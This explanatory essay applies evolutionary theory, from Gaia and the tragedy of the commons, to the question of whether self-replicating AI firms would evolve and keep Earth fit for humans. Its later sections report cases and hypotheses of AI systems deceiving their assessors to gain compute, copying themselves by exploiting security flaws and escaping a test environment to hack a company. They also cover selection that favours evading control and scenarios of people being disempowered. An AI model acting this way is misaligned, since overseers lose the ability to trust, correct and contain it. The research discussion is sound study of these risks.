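This coincidence depends on a black daisy warming its own patch more than the rest of the planet. A gas spreads through the entire atmosphere, so an organism that used its own resources to produce a useful gas would benefit no more than its neighbours. The gas would be a public good, open to the same cheating as the enzyme in the chemostat. Selection can still favour releasing a gas as waste, but nothing ensures that the waste will improve the climate.

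### A population of one

The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle raised this difficulty in 1981, and Richard Dawkins developed it the following year. Natural selection can produce temperature control in animals because those that control their temperature better leave more offspring. Planets don't reproduce, and Earth doesn't compete with a population of other planets. If an organism gained by damaging the climate, selection among biospheres would not have given Earth a defence against it. Worden (2009), in *Notes from the Greenhouse World*, calls this the "population of one" problem and reports that even Lovelock conceded the point.

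One reply is that selection may not require reproduction. Doolittle himself argued in 2014 that if things differ in how well they survive, features that aid survival will become more common among those that remain, even if none of them reproduces or competes. In 2018 he and Andrew Inkpen applied similar reasoning to processes such as the nitrogen cycle. The species that carry out each step may change, but a cycle that many different species can keep going will persist.

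Suppose a million planets have life and each goes through ten crises. Planets with a regulated climate have a 99% chance of surviving each crisis, and the rest have a 50% chance. If 10,000 planets start with regulation, about 9,040 of them survive, along with about 970 of the others. The share of planets with regulation rises from 1% to about 90%. If only ten planets start with regulation, about nine of them survive, along with about 980 unregulated planets that were lucky.

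Persistence can therefore act as a filter, but a weaker one than ordinary natural selection. An animal with a slightly better way of keeping warm leaves many offspring that can inherit the trait, and any of them may improve on it. A planet that survives has more time to acquire another safeguard, but it doesn't make copies of the one it has. Survival alone therefore explains regulation well only if regulation arises fairly often.

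### When does a shared atmosphere become stable?

Another reply is that one planet can go through many communities in turn. If a community destabilises its climate and some species survive, they form a different community, which may be more stable. Tim Lenton and colleagues called this sequential selection, and Worden tested it in a family of models called Greenhouse World.

In the simplest version, one species consumes a gas that doesn't warm the planet and releases one that does. The second gas slowly turns back into the first. If the whole system consisted of the first gas, the temperature would be 0, and if it consisted of the second, 100. The species can survive within 10 degrees of its preferred temperature. Mutations change this preference slightly, and variants that prefer something closer to the current temperature spread. Worden's equations, with a total mass of 1, give the following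 path:

| Preferred temperature | Planet's temperature | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.5 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 39.0 | 9.0 |
| 40 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| 45 | 47.8 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 48.0 | 0 |

Better-adapted organisms use up more of the first gas and release more of the second, so the planet warms as they adapt. At first, the gap between the planet's temperature and the one that suits them best nearly reaches the 10 degrees that would kill them. But each degree of adaptation warms the planet by less than a degree, so the gap closes. The warming levels off because, in these equations, the greenhouse gas can never outweigh the organisms that produce it, which limits the temperature to 50. If each degree of adaptation had warmed the planet by more than a degree, the gap would have widened until the species died out by evolutionary suicide, even though every successful variant was better suited to the climate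 it was born into.

This version leaves out the cheater that worried Doolittle and Dawkins, because mutations change only the preferred temperature and no variant can stop producing the gas. The larger versions test more, because new species arrive with randomly chosen food and waste gases. A random community usually loses species until it reaches a stable arrangement, then evolves until it stops changing. Worden then adds another species, and the process repeats. One simulated planet settled into an evolutionarily stable community 17 times and passed through more than 25 arrangements before everything on it died.

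Some of the extinctions along the way were not tragedies of the commons. In one case, a newcomer consumed a gas whose breakdown products fed two other species. One of them soon starved. The other survived until the newcomer adapted to the climate and used the gas more efficiently, which left the survivor too little food. Worden calls this second extinction "evolutionary murder", because the evolution of other species killed the victim. The newcomer did not suffer from the harm it caused in either case, whereas in a tragedy of the commons it would have. In a few communities, two species control the temperature, which always settles halfway between the temperatures they prefer. If they prefer 40 and 50, the planet stays at 45, and every other species has to adapt to that or die.

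The final collapse was a tragedy of the commons. A slightly better-adapted invader displaced two species and cooled the planet a little. The cold slowed the remaining species, which then released less waste gas, and this cooled the planet further until nothing could live there. This invasion succeeded only because of a small imperfection in the simulation, but other runs collapsed without such an imperfection.

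Whether a community recovers depends on how its survivors respond to the changed environment. If the climate has cooled, the temperature recovers if the survivors release more greenhouse gas in response, but falls further if they release less. Sequential selection can work only when a collapse leaves enough species to form a different community.

Worden takes these results as support for Gaia, because total collapse usually came only after 10 to 30 changes in the community. That implies a collapse risk of very roughly 3 to 10% per change. At 5%, a planet has a 36% chance of surviving 20 changes but only a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. Worden suggests that a community with a consumer for every gas might become immune to invasion, but had too little data to test this. Without such immunity, trial and error mainly delays collapse.

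### Oxygen and ice

The palaeontologist Peter Ward proposed the opposite of the Gaia hypothesis in a 2009 book. He named his hypothesis after Medea, who killed her own children in Greek myth. Ward argues that life tends to make its planet less habitable, because organisms multiply and release waste regardless of the consequences. One of his main examples is the rise of oxygen.

Cyanobacteria get energy from sunlight through a process that splits water and releases oxygen as waste. This gave them an enormous advantage because water is nearly everywhere. Oxygen can poison organisms that have no defences against it, but a cyanobacterium that limited its photosynthesis would have grown less and still been exposed to the oxygen that others released. Similarly, a slow-growing *Paenibacillus* cell is still exposed to the acid that other cells produce in its flask.

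Geologists agree that the early atmosphere contained almost no oxygen and that a lasting rise began roughly 2.4 billion years ago. The main evidence is a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with hardly any oxygen and disappears from younger rocks. They also agree that photosynthesis supplied the oxygen and that ice sheets left deposits several times in the same broad period. At least one of these glaciations seems to have reached the tropics.

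Researchers are much less certain that oxygen caused the ice. The Sun was then about a sixth dimmer than now, and methane may have helped keep the planet warm. Oxygen removes methane from the air, so its rise could have triggered a severe glaciation. But researchers don't know how much methane there was, and some of the glacial deposits may be older than the lasting rise of oxygen. Fresh volcanic rock could also have cooled the planet as it weathered, because weathering takes carbon dioxide out of the air. The date when cyanobacteria evolved is also uncertain by hundreds of millions of years.

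Many microbes must have lost places to live when oxygen rose, and the event is often described as a mass extinction. But microbes leave few identifiable fossils, so there is no count of the species that died. Microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud, deep water and animals' guts.

Nothing restrained the cyanobacteria, as Ward says, but they were not ruined, and the oxygen they released later allowed other cells to extract about 15 times as much energy from sugar. If the main victims were other species, the episode is closer to Worden's evolutionary murder than to a tragedy of the commons. It doesn't support Gaia much better. A frozen planet probably thaws because volcanoes keep adding carbon dioxide to the air while ice-covered rock absorbs very little of it, a process that can rescue life without help from living things.

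### What survivors can observe

Life on Earth has survived every disaster in its history. That would be true even if life destroyed itself on most inhabited planets, because people could only have evolved on a planet where life lasted long enough. Life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years is therefore weak evidence that life is usually safe.

Among the million planets above, most survivors are regulated if regulation is common at the start, but most are merely lucky if it is rare. An observer on a surviving planet would find ten past crises in either case. To judge whether the planet was regulated or lucky, the observer would need to know how often regulation arises, which can't be inferred from one planet's survival.

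Evidence from the rise of oxygen has the same bias. Large, active animals probably need plenty of oxygen, so any that study their planet's past are likely to find that oxygen rose, however rarely this happens elsewhere, and to regard the rise as an improvement. They could also find a severe glaciation, but only one that ended in time for them to evolve.

Researchers can partly avoid this bias by measuring how the climate responds to disturbances now, instead of inferring its stability from the fact that it has lasted. A survey of other planets would be better still, if it could detect both planets that have life and planets where life has died out.

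## Would self-replicating AI firms evolve by natural selection?

Unlike a planet, a business run by AI could leave offspring that inherit its safeguards. Self-replicating AI firms, which could turn their earnings into more copies of themselves or of their AIs, would easily meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But the firms' behavior would depend on whether people choose which AIs and firms to copy, as people still do in late 2026, or whether any firm that earns enough can copy itself.

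### Lewontin's conditions and ordinary firms

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ in body or behaviour, these differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. None of the principles depends on genes, so they can apply to firms.

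Firms vary, and some do better than others. Inheritance is harder to find, because a successful bakery usually grows instead of founding other bakeries. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce, much as Doolittle argued for planets. This kind of selection is weaker than selection with reproduction.

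In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines, a firm's settled ways of hiring, setting prices or deciding when to invest, as the equivalent of genes. Firms with profitable routines tend to expand, so those routines come to govern more of the industry. Unlike an animal, though, a firm that does badly can change its routines or copy a competitor's. Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen, who also apply Darwin's theory to economics, distinguish the routines that pass from firm to firm from the firms themselves, which make a profit or go bankrupt. The distinction matters for AI because a developer can license one model to thousands of firms, which spreads the model without any firm reproducing.

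Selection on ordinary firms is weak. A well-run firm may fail through bad luck, while a badly run one may survive for years on loans. The owners of a profitable firm may spend the profits instead of expanding. When a firm does found another, the new staff copy its routines imperfectly.

A simple calculation shows how much imperfect inheritance matters. Suppose that half the firms in an industry cut corners on safety, and that they found three successors for every two that careful firms found. Some successors keep their parent's policy, and the rest pick one of the two policies at random:

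| Successors that keep their parent's policy | Firms that cut corners after one generation | Firms that cut corners in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 52% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% |
| 90% | 59% | 87% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% |

Cutting corners is equally profitable in every row. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, explains such results with an equation that George Price published in 1972:

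change in a trait's average = cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + *t*

Here *z* is the trait, *f* is the number of successors a firm leaves, *F* is the average number, and *t* is the average change in the trait between parent and successor. In the top row, selection adds 10 percentage points in the first generation and careless inheritance removes 8, but in the long run the two effects cancel.

### What exact copying changes

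An AI firm could pass on far more of itself than a firm staffed by people, because it could copy its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) as well as its written policies, whereas nobody can copy an experienced workforce. This would move firms towards the bottom row of the table.

Copying could also be much faster. A policy that gives firms 1% more successors than their rivals takes about 920 rounds of copying to spread from 1% of firms to 99%. If firms founded successors once a decade, that would take 9,200 years. At one round a day, it would take two and a half years, although firms would have to earn the money for each new copy's computers.

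However, exact copying may leave little variation for selection to act on. If every firm runs the same AI under the same policies, no version can outcompete another. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers will try only a tiny fraction of possible designs, because computing power is expensive and new models build on old ones.

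But AIs that share a model can still differ in their instructions, and this may be enough for natural selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 AI agents, all running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each round, every agent received 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic problem, whether or not the answer was right. In one market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units. In the other, mistakes had no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced.

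Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a copy of one of the five most profitable agents, after an AI had rewritten the copied instructions with some variation. In a third set of populations, they removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents at random too. They ran each version ten times for 25 rounds:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
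|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent that used 309 tokens per round in the token market lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote out their working were more accurate but ran out of money sooner. Instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" spread, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The agents had no information about payments or bankruptcy, so they could not have planned this. A bias in the rewriting cannot explain the fall in accuracy either, because accuracy tended to rise without selection.

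The experiment shows that selection can quickly change the behaviour of agents that share one model, including behaviour that nobody had put a price on. But the researchers, not the agents, did the copying. The agents also earned full price for wrong answers, which is rare in real markets because customers who check the arithmetic would go elsewhere.

An AI firm could also design its changes instead of waiting for useful random ones. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares natural selection with two alternatives. In the first, successors inherit what their predecessors learned. In the second, an AI also generates and selects its own variants. When learning works well enough, the first adapts faster than natural selection, and the second is faster still. Neither corrects a mistaken goal, so a firm with a faulty measure of success would just arrive sooner at whatever behaviour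 that measure rewards.

Designed change doesn't guarantee higher fitness. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors while people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. A successful AI may design poor successors. If one lineage quadruples in the first generation and then stops growing, while another doubles every generation, then after three generations the first has grown fourfold and the second eightfold. Long-run success in the model therefore depends on average growth over many generations, and a lineage's fitness can even decline to zero.

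Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest level within reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy, one whose descendants stay just like it. Selection is therefore dependable in this model because AIs can make exact copies, which ordinary firms cannot.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will give AIs traits that endanger people. The argument has five steps:

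1. AIs become cheaper and faster than human workers. Companies and armed forces that let AIs make more of their decisions outcompete those that don't.
2. Many different AIs exist at once. Developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. An AI that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. One that is hard to switch off outlasts one that is easy to switch off.
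4. Kinship and reciprocity sustain cooperation among animals, but they are unlikely to make AIs cooperate with people once AIs are far more capable.
5. As selfish AIs gain influence, people lose control over the design of later ones, so natural selection has more say in what comes next.

Hendrycks doesn't regard this outcome as inevitable, and proposes building constraints into AIs and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

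The argument depends mostly on its third step. Lewontin's conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not that selfish ones will. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the same process produced careless agents in one market and careful ones in the other. To predict which kind of firm will spread, we need to know which traits lead to more copies.

### Does AI evolution resemble domestication?

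Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people chose which dogs would reproduce. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that AI evolution is more like dog breeding. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. In their view, Hendrycks shows only that AIs will undergo selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, but his conclusions hold only for selection without a breeder.

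They add that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe. An army could select AIs for their ability to kill, as some people have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition must make AI more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines with poor records and regulators enforce standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and its developers understand it less well. Another difference is that airline passengers face the danger themselves. If the harm falls on outsiders instead, a firm's customers have less reason to leave, so protection depends more on law.

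Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who published a paper on "evolvable AI" in April 2026, think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their reasons. Farmers selected animals for traits that left people in control, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which could help the AIs deceive people and escape. Imperfect control also favours AIs that evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

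Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a poor guide to AI firms, because a chess program has no money and no way to buy computers.

The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and users may select for traits that its developers tried to remove. Boudry answers that thousands of people also bred dogs independently, and that any resulting harm still comes from human intentions. That may be right as a matter of definition, but it doesn't make the outcome easier to control. Nobody chooses what the whole population becomes if a thousand users each keep whichever copy makes them the most money.

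Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance, long before anyone understood genetics. But a dog doesn't try to get bred by behaving well only when the breeder is watching. Harris shows that this difference could matter, because if an AI can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving its assessors, selection increases both traits, even though people control all the copying. Honeybees face a similar problem when they fail to recognise the eggs of Cape honeybee workers.

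Boudry and Friederich doubt that deceptiveness would build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. Retraining will work only if the companies detect most of the deception, since otherwise it also favours models that hide it better. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove one opportunity for deception, but the token count in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was objective, and selecting on it still ruined the agents' accuracy.

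### Where things stand in late 2026

People, or companies that people control, own the firms that use AI agents. AI systems generally can't own property or sign contracts in their own right, so a firm that left every decision to AI would still need someone to hold its bank account and answer for its debts. Even owners who rarely check on their AIs can shut them down or stop paying for computing power.

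Neither side in the debate describes a firm that supports itself and founds copies of itself without human involvement. One of the closest approaches to open-ended AI evolution is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents modify themselves and the more successful versions produce successors. According to Boudry, human designers chose the coding tests used to measure that success.

AI systems can already do some of what independent replication would require. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. The researchers acknowledge that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution. Sustaining a copy is also harder than making one, because the copy would need computing power indefinitely and would have to survive people's attempts to remove it.

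Readers commenting on *What Does AI Want?* point to a recent incident in which an agent system using OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not that natural selection has begun, since that would require copies that last, differ and compete.

Boudry expects that some AIs will eventually go feral, but thinks defenders would contain them much as they contain computer viruses. He still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators also need measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI system can evolve. Intelligence would be an inadequate measure, because the danger also depends on whether the system around the AI can copy, vary and select.

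### When selection would set firms' behaviour

Natural selection would determine how AI firms behave only if copying depended on a firm's earnings and not on anyone's approval. Many rival firms would have to exist, because a single owner of all the copies could change their policies at will. Copies would also have to inherit the policies that earned more, and the firms would need to go through enough rounds of copying before people intervened.

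Selection would favour firms that break the law only if the law were weak or easy to evade, because an effective law makes obeying it more profitable. If breaking a rule earns a firm $1 million and the fine is $5 million, breaking it pays whenever inspectors catch fewer than one offender in five. Below that rate, firms that break the rule can afford more copies than firms that obey it, and selection also favours any trick that makes offenders harder to catch.

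Selection among AI firms can continue even if each firm plans its own evolution, as Boudry and Friederich expect highly intelligent AIs to do instead of submitting to blind selection. Suppose two firms start with the same number of copies, and one deliberately limits itself to doubling every year while the other triples. After ten years, the second will have 58 times as many copies as the first, however carefully both designed their successors. The first firm could keep its limit without falling behind only if it stopped its rival from growing or got it to accept the same limit.

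## Would competing AI firms keep Earth fit for humans?

Competition alone would probably not keep Earth fit for humans. AI firms would have some reason to protect the resources they need, especially if they planned ahead, but no reason to protect a climate or farmland that only people need. Laws and treaties could give them a reason, and can do things that no policing in nature can. But these laws and treaties work only while governments have the power to control the firms and a reason to use it.

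If many rival AI firms can use their earnings to make copies of themselves without anyone's approval, whether they ruin the resources they share will depend on the same conditions as it does among phages, mites and bees.

### One atmosphere and no spare

Phages evolved restraint when they stayed near the neighbours they harmed, because variants that killed bacteria faster ran out of them first. A long-lived gas such as carbon dioxide spreads around the world within a year or two, so a firm that releases it harms its rivals as much as itself. In this respect the atmosphere is like the well-mixed flask in which *Paenibacillus* acidified itself to death. Soil and groundwater stay where they are, so a firm that ruins them bears more of the damage. But an AI firm that had used up one region's water could copy its software to another region in seconds, much as killer mites drift to a new plant,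 although it would have to pay for new buildings and power stations.

Restrained phages also needed other cultures to spread into. Earth has only one atmosphere and no competing planets that could replace it, so selection among planets can't favor restraint among AI firms.

Competition between countries, as rival groups, may make matters worse. Suppose an activity earns a country's firms 1 unit and does 3 units of damage worldwide. If a fifth of the damage falls on that country, it loses 0.6 and gains 0.4 overall, so countries that allow the activity outgrow those that forbid it. Competition between groups favours restraint only when most of the damage stays inside the group that causes it. Damage to a lake within one country's borders may stay mostly in that country, but damage to the air spreads to others.

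Exclusive control has the same limit, because no one can close off a share of the atmosphere for their own use. The nearest equivalent is a quota on each firm's emissions, which someone would have to enforce.

### Three kinds of resource

Evolutionary suicide is possible if the firms depend on a resource that collapses once it is degraded past a threshold. Low Earth orbit may be one such resource. If satellites and debris become dense enough, collisions produce fragments faster than the fragments fall back to Earth, and the orbit can stay unusable for generations. If firms depended on satellites, and those that launched more grew faster, selection could carry them past that point. The human economy is another such resource for now, because people run the mines, power grids and chip factories that any AI firm needs. Firms that wrecked it before they could replace it would stop working too.

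Other essential resources have no threshold, and competition for them would probably lead to waste. Sunlight arrives at the same rate however fiercely firms compete for it. They might spend heavily on seizing and defending sunny land, much as plants put wood into growing taller, leaving less for anything else. The firms would survive, but people might lose farmland to solar panels.

The remaining resources are those that people need but the firms don't. Destroying these wouldn't slow the firms down. People would then be bystanders, like the microbes that lost their habitat when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen.

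Oxygen itself is an unlikely first loss, since burning all known reserves of coal, oil and gas would use up less than 1% of it. Heat is a more realistic danger. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Spread over the planet's surface, this comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, which hardly affects the global climate. A hundred times as much would add 4 watts per square metre, about the same as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in under seven years. (Solar panels add much less heat than reactors or fuel do, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.)

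Firms would eventually have their own reason to stop warming the planet, because computers are harder to cool in hot surroundings. But computer chips commonly run at over 60°C, while a person can't survive for long in saturated air at 35°C. Firms could therefore stop at a temperature machines can tolerate and still make much of the planet deadly to people. People would then be in the same position as the species in Worden's models that don't control the temperature.

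### How far equal firms would go

Frank's model, in which selfishness brings a larger share of a smaller total, gives a rough idea of how much of a common good competing firms would leave. Suppose that there are *N* equal firms and that each becomes more selfish until going further would lower its own return. Like a group of *N* strangers, they stop at a selfishness of 1 − 1/*N*, and 1/*N* of the common good is left. The last two columns show what happens if one firm then becomes completely selfish while the others stay where they are:

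| Number of firms | Selfishness at which all stop | Common good left | Change in the return of a firm that goes to 1 | Its lead over each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | −33% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10% | −1.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% | −0.01% | 1% |

With ten firms, a firm that cared only about its own earnings would not take that last step to complete selfishness, because it would lose 1.1%. But if firms turn their earnings into copies, selection favors firms that earn more than their rivals. The completely selfish firm earns 11% more than each rival, so its copies become more common, even though every firm is poorer than before. In one closed group, this continues until nothing is left. It happens more easily with more firms, because the step then costs the firm that takes it less.

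Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came close to testing selection of this kind. They had three AI models write strategies for simple games, in the form of short programs. Some prompts asked for strategies that served the group and others for selfish ones. A population of 512 simulated users then played in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, every user compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other had earned more. The simulations ran for 2,000 generations. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best:

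| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded strategies, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded strategies, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster, which takes half the group | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Small groups probably did better for the same reason that small founding groups help cooperative bacteria. By chance, some groups of four contain only group-minded strategies, and their high payoffs attract imitators. This happens much less often in groups of 64, and it couldn't happen if everyone belonged to one group, as firms that share the atmosphere do. The figures depend on how strongly users favour higher payoffs, but Willis and colleagues found that larger groups were riskier at every strength they tried.

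### What foresight can protect

Selection drove the consumers in the harvesting model past the point of collapse because each step brought an immediate advantage. A firm that can predict a collapse may stop short of it. Suppose the common good in Frank's model collapses if less than 20% is left. Ten firms that each went to 0.9 would destroy it. If they all know the threshold, they can stop at 0.8, where each gets 0.2 instead of the 0.1 it would get at 0.9 without a threshold. None gains by going further, since even a slight increase would leave it with nothing. A known threshold can therefore make firms that plan ahead better off.

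This works only if the firms trust one another to stop. If nine firms are already at 0.9, the tenth can't save the common good even by taking nothing, because only 19% would be left. Stopping in time is also harder when nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, as is often the case with climates and fisheries.

Foresight can also lead an owner to destroy a resource. Suppose a forest holds $100 million worth of timber and grows by 3% a year. Its owner can cut $3 million worth every year forever, or fell everything and invest the money in AI copies that return 20%, or $20 million a year. An owner interested only in profit would fell it. Exclusive control therefore protects a living resource only if it grows about as fast as the owner's other investments. Few forests or fish stocks could grow as fast as a firm that copies itself.

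A firm that plans ahead can also foresee being outgrown by less restrained competitors, and might give up restraint for that reason. Foresight only helps a firm pursue its own goals. If those goals don't include keeping people alive, the firm could predict exactly when a region would become too hot for them and have no reason to change its plans.

### AI agents that share a resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private and then talk to one another. The remaining fish double, up to the limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, kept its resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs,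 and most of the others never did. Adding a greedy newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents lowered the figure to 33%. Overuse was 21% lower when the agents could talk. They also did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Those models are now far out of date, but more capable models haven't reliably solved the problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain a public good, while ordinary models cooperated about as well as people do. The reasoning models tended to work out what benefited them individually.

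In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, most models managed a simple pool well when all the agents were equal. Four agents share $120, and what they leave doubles each round, up to the same limit. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point and costs the group 3 points, shared equally. These are the same gain and loss as in the example of the ten users, though here only four share the loss. Borah then let one agent choose after the others, first with the same limit on its take and then with none. The table gives the share of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted 12 rounds:

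| Model | Equal agents | One agent chooses last | One agent chooses last, without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The powerful agent could take more than the others but received only a quarter of the points from what remained, so it had no larger stake in the pool than they did. A firm that owned most of the world's machines, by contrast, would bear most of the damage to anything machines need, so it might hold back.

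In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how scarcity affects AI agents' use of a shared energy reserve. In each test, four copies of one model drew on a reserve that refilled fastest at a medium level. The agents could not communicate and were told to keep their own electricity running. All three models tested preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, they overdrew the reserve. Within five to seven rounds it had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest, which left the agents with less electricity later.

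Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. By the study's calculations, purely self-interested agents that valued each round at 95% of the one before would have sustained the reserve. The models acted as if they gave future rounds much less weight. All three were small or mid-range, so stronger models might plan better.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Five agents picked apples in an orchard where a picked apple grew back only if others remained nearby. They played five trials under the same hidden rules and could not communicate. Every team stripped the orchard before a trial ended. Teams of Opus 5.5 made it last much longer than the other teams, but their restraint weakened after the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents concluded that others would take whatever they left.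 One wrote in its notes: "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model, so running identical AIs is not enough to make firms trust one another.

When Opus 5.5 played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did without Opus. In a second game, apples grew only if someone cleaned a river. Opus kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus team. One careful firm might therefore provide a public good, such as removing a pollutant from the air, but couldn't save a resource by leaving its share for others. Opus also earned far less in the river game than it did when playing with copies of itself, and a firm in that position would fall behind its rivals. Guo and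 colleagues used only three versions of each game per model, so small differences between models mean little.

Similar AIs can still coordinate in ways that cells can't. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without letting the agents communicate. When each agent tried to predict what the others would do, the total gain was 207. When each agent instead worked out a fair division of the task from the situation they could all see, then took the part that matched its assigned role, the total gain was 400. But all the agents reasoned in the same way, so the result doesn't show whether the division would hold if one agent took more than its part.

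### How people could become bystanders

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how firms could destroy what people need without any of them intending to. In the first of several stories, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People enjoy cheap goods, and regulators can't keep up. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run out.

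In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate and countries with loose rules boom while strict ones fall behind. Competition to produce more leads to the same result each time, so Critch thinks fixing or shutting down one company would not be enough. In the fastest version, three automated organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth into sectors. Exclusive control solves the organisations' own commons problem, but people own none of the sectors and still die.

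These stories don make clear when an AI firm that faithfully served its shareholders would start using its resources against them, since such a firm could be just as automated and efficient as any other. Loyalty to shareholders would rule out some of what Critch describes, but not a tragedy of the commons, because Hardin's herdsmen each served their own interests and together ruined the pasture. Loyal firms would still leave their owners alive, informed and able to vote for limits.

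Critch proposes two remedies. The first is to ensure every AI has a strong preference against pushing people aside. The second is to reduce the pressure to compete and find ways for firms to cooperate more. The orchard experiment suggests that the first could easily fail without the second, because the agent that held back stopped doing so when others did not hold back.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments have mostly served human needs so far because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AIs did the work and firms sold mainly to other firms, that dependence would end, even if every AI followed its instructions exactly.

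A firm that needs human customers and workers is much like myxoma virus, a parasite that could not spread without rabbits. A firm that can survive on trade with other firms is more like the chytrid fungus, which hardly needs the corroboree frogs it kills.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A hectare of good farmland in the American Midwest yields maize worth roughly $2,000 a year, while solar panels on it might produce $30,000 worth of electricity before costs. Such land is still farmed today because demand for electricity is limited. Firms that could turn any amount of power into profit would remove that limit, and they could outbid farmers without breaking a law or wishing anyone harm.

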